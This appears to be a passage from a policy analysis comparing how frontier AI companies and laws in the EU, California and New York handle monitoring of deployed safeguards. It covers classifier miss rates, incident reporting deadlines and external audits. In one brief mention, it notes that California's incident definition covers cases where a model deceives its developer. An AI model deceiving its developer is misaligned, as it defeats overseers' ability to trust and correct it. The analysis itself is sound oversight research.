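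The two reviewers also seem to disagree about xAI's monitoring. According to its Future of Life Institute entry on risk treatment, xAI monitors live use of its Grok model on the social network X and regularly reviews its benchmarks. SaferAI gives xAI 0% on criterion 3.2.2.1, but that criterion covers measuring how often filters fail, which is different from monitoring how a model behaves.

For this mark, Stelling and colleagues seem to quote xAI's February 2025 draft, in which the company said it would immediately notify the police of an imminent threat. In the August version, the company said only that it "may" notify them. Both passages are about responding to a known danger, so using the correct August version would probably not have changed the score.

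### What three companies promise about safeguards in use

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), which SaferAI scored, set requirements for models that needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within an accepted range of risk, and review the system's performance "on a reasonable cadence". According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also had to revisit and reapprove its safeguards at least once a year.

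Specifying evidence in advance prevents a company from choosing favourable measurements later. But "reasonable cadence" could mean daily or yearly, and the report Anthropic published under this policy set few numerical thresholds for action. Annual approval is also far too infrequent to catch a total failure of the biology classifier in time.

Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that this version removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The new policy is built around safety roadmaps and periodic risk reports. A risk report can give outsiders much more detail than a short commitment, but it covers only what the company knows to look for. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 report did not cover the gap on its human feedback platforms.

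Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a Safeguards Report before the company decides whether its protections are sufficient. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, their measured effectiveness and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decisions.

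A Safeguards Report could provide the baseline that later monitoring needs. But OpenAI only lists tests it might run on its safeguards, without committing to any particular one. It also doesn't set a test result below which a safeguard would count as having failed.

Google DeepMind's post-deployment commitments became weaker between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 listed what the company would monitor after release, including misuse incidents, continued tests of its safeguards and statistics on how it escalates problems. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". Version 2.0 also stated that red-teaming and new threat models would lead to updates of the safety case, while version 3.0 says the company may update it if it considers this necessary.

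Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's mark for these changes. They acknowledge that a company can simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, but outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the company explains the change.

Some frameworks also let the required level of protection depend on competitors. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly if it did. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows comparisons with competitors to help justify a release.

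The companies reason that one developer's safeguards prevent little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But under these clauses, a safeguard that has fallen below its threshold could meet the requirement again because the company lowered the threshold. To check a claim that a safeguard is still effective, an outsider therefore needs dated records of both the threshold and the safeguard's performance.

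### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justify them, and add safety margins in case a safeguard fails. They must also keep suitable safeguards in place throughout the model's life.

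The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than the American laws to requiring evidence that safeguards remain effective. Signatories monitor their models after release and send the EU's AI Office a report on each one. They must update the report if they have reason to think something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety, and at least every six months for their most capable models. A large rise in a classifier's miss rate should trigger an update. But the Code doesn't set a maximum miss rate or detection delay, so a company with poor monitoring could honestly say it had no reason to update its report.

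California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties to assess how effective those safeguards are. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to keep measuring this after release.

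A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague commitments. A developer that promises a miss rate below 1% could be fined when the rate reaches 2%, but it would be much harder to fine one that promises "appropriate safeguards" for the same failure.

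New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

The reporting deadlines in California and New York don't limit how long a failure can go unnoticed:

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
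| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

A developer that took 54 days to notice a problem, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, could still meet either deadline, and one that never noticed would have nothing to report.

Many breaches wouldn't count as serious incidents. California's definition mostly covers events that have caused harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If the biology classifier missed 2% of harmful requests for two months and nobody was known to have been hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. A law meant to ensure that safeguards stay effective would make the breach itself reportable, which again requires a numerical threshold.

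### Who can check

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and recommend action to companies. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue over violations. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Employees may be the first to know that nobody is checking an alarm, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers.

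Each of these bodies can act on a problem it knows about, but none receives continuous data on how well safeguards work. The public sees even less. California lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

The companies' commitments to outside review are weakest for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI scored 50% for outside review mainly because it commits to regular external assessments of its security against theft, but it makes no such commitment for its deployed safeguards. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. An auditor could therefore confirm that staff had reviewed a safeguard every quarter without discovering that it didn't work.

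G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, made the strongest promise on external audits and scored 90% on that criterion. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Even G42 scored only 25% for outside review of how it monitors its safeguards.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. Readers have less reason to trust a favourable report if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

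The value of the Illinois audits will depend on whether the auditors test safeguards or only read documents. Even a test with planted requests would show only how the safeguards worked that day. If audits were yearly, a lasting fault would continue for an average of six months before the next one. Because the developer's own alarms operate every day, auditors would learn more by checking them and running unannounced drills.

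### Promises and practice

A review of frameworks can't show whether companies do what they have promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company will score too low if it has strong internal practices but a short framework, and too high if it makes detailed promises and ignores them. The criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. A company that set its maximum miss rate at 50% would still get credit for having a numerical threshold.

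There is some evidence that companies don't always keep such promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found that companies complied unevenly with earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had also included thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and that the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. xAI may have had good reasons to remove them, but a threshold can't reassure anyone if the company drops it after a model crosses it.

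Reviewers also reach different results. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. These scores are compatible because a company can write a detailed policy and do little else, or the reverse. A framework score therefore doesn't measure how safe a company's products are.

Developers may leave out some details deliberately. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta withholds the steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons, and that Anthropic shares its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. Publishing either the steps or the list could help an attacker.

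That argument is much weaker for the numbers that outsiders need. An attacker would benefit from knowing which conversations a developer samples or how many misses trigger its alarm, but would gain little from knowing that the classifier is allowed to miss at most 1% of harmful requests, or that staff took four hours to respond to last quarter's drill. A developer could publish the limit and past results, and show the sampling rules and alarm settings only to an auditor who checks that the published figures are correct.
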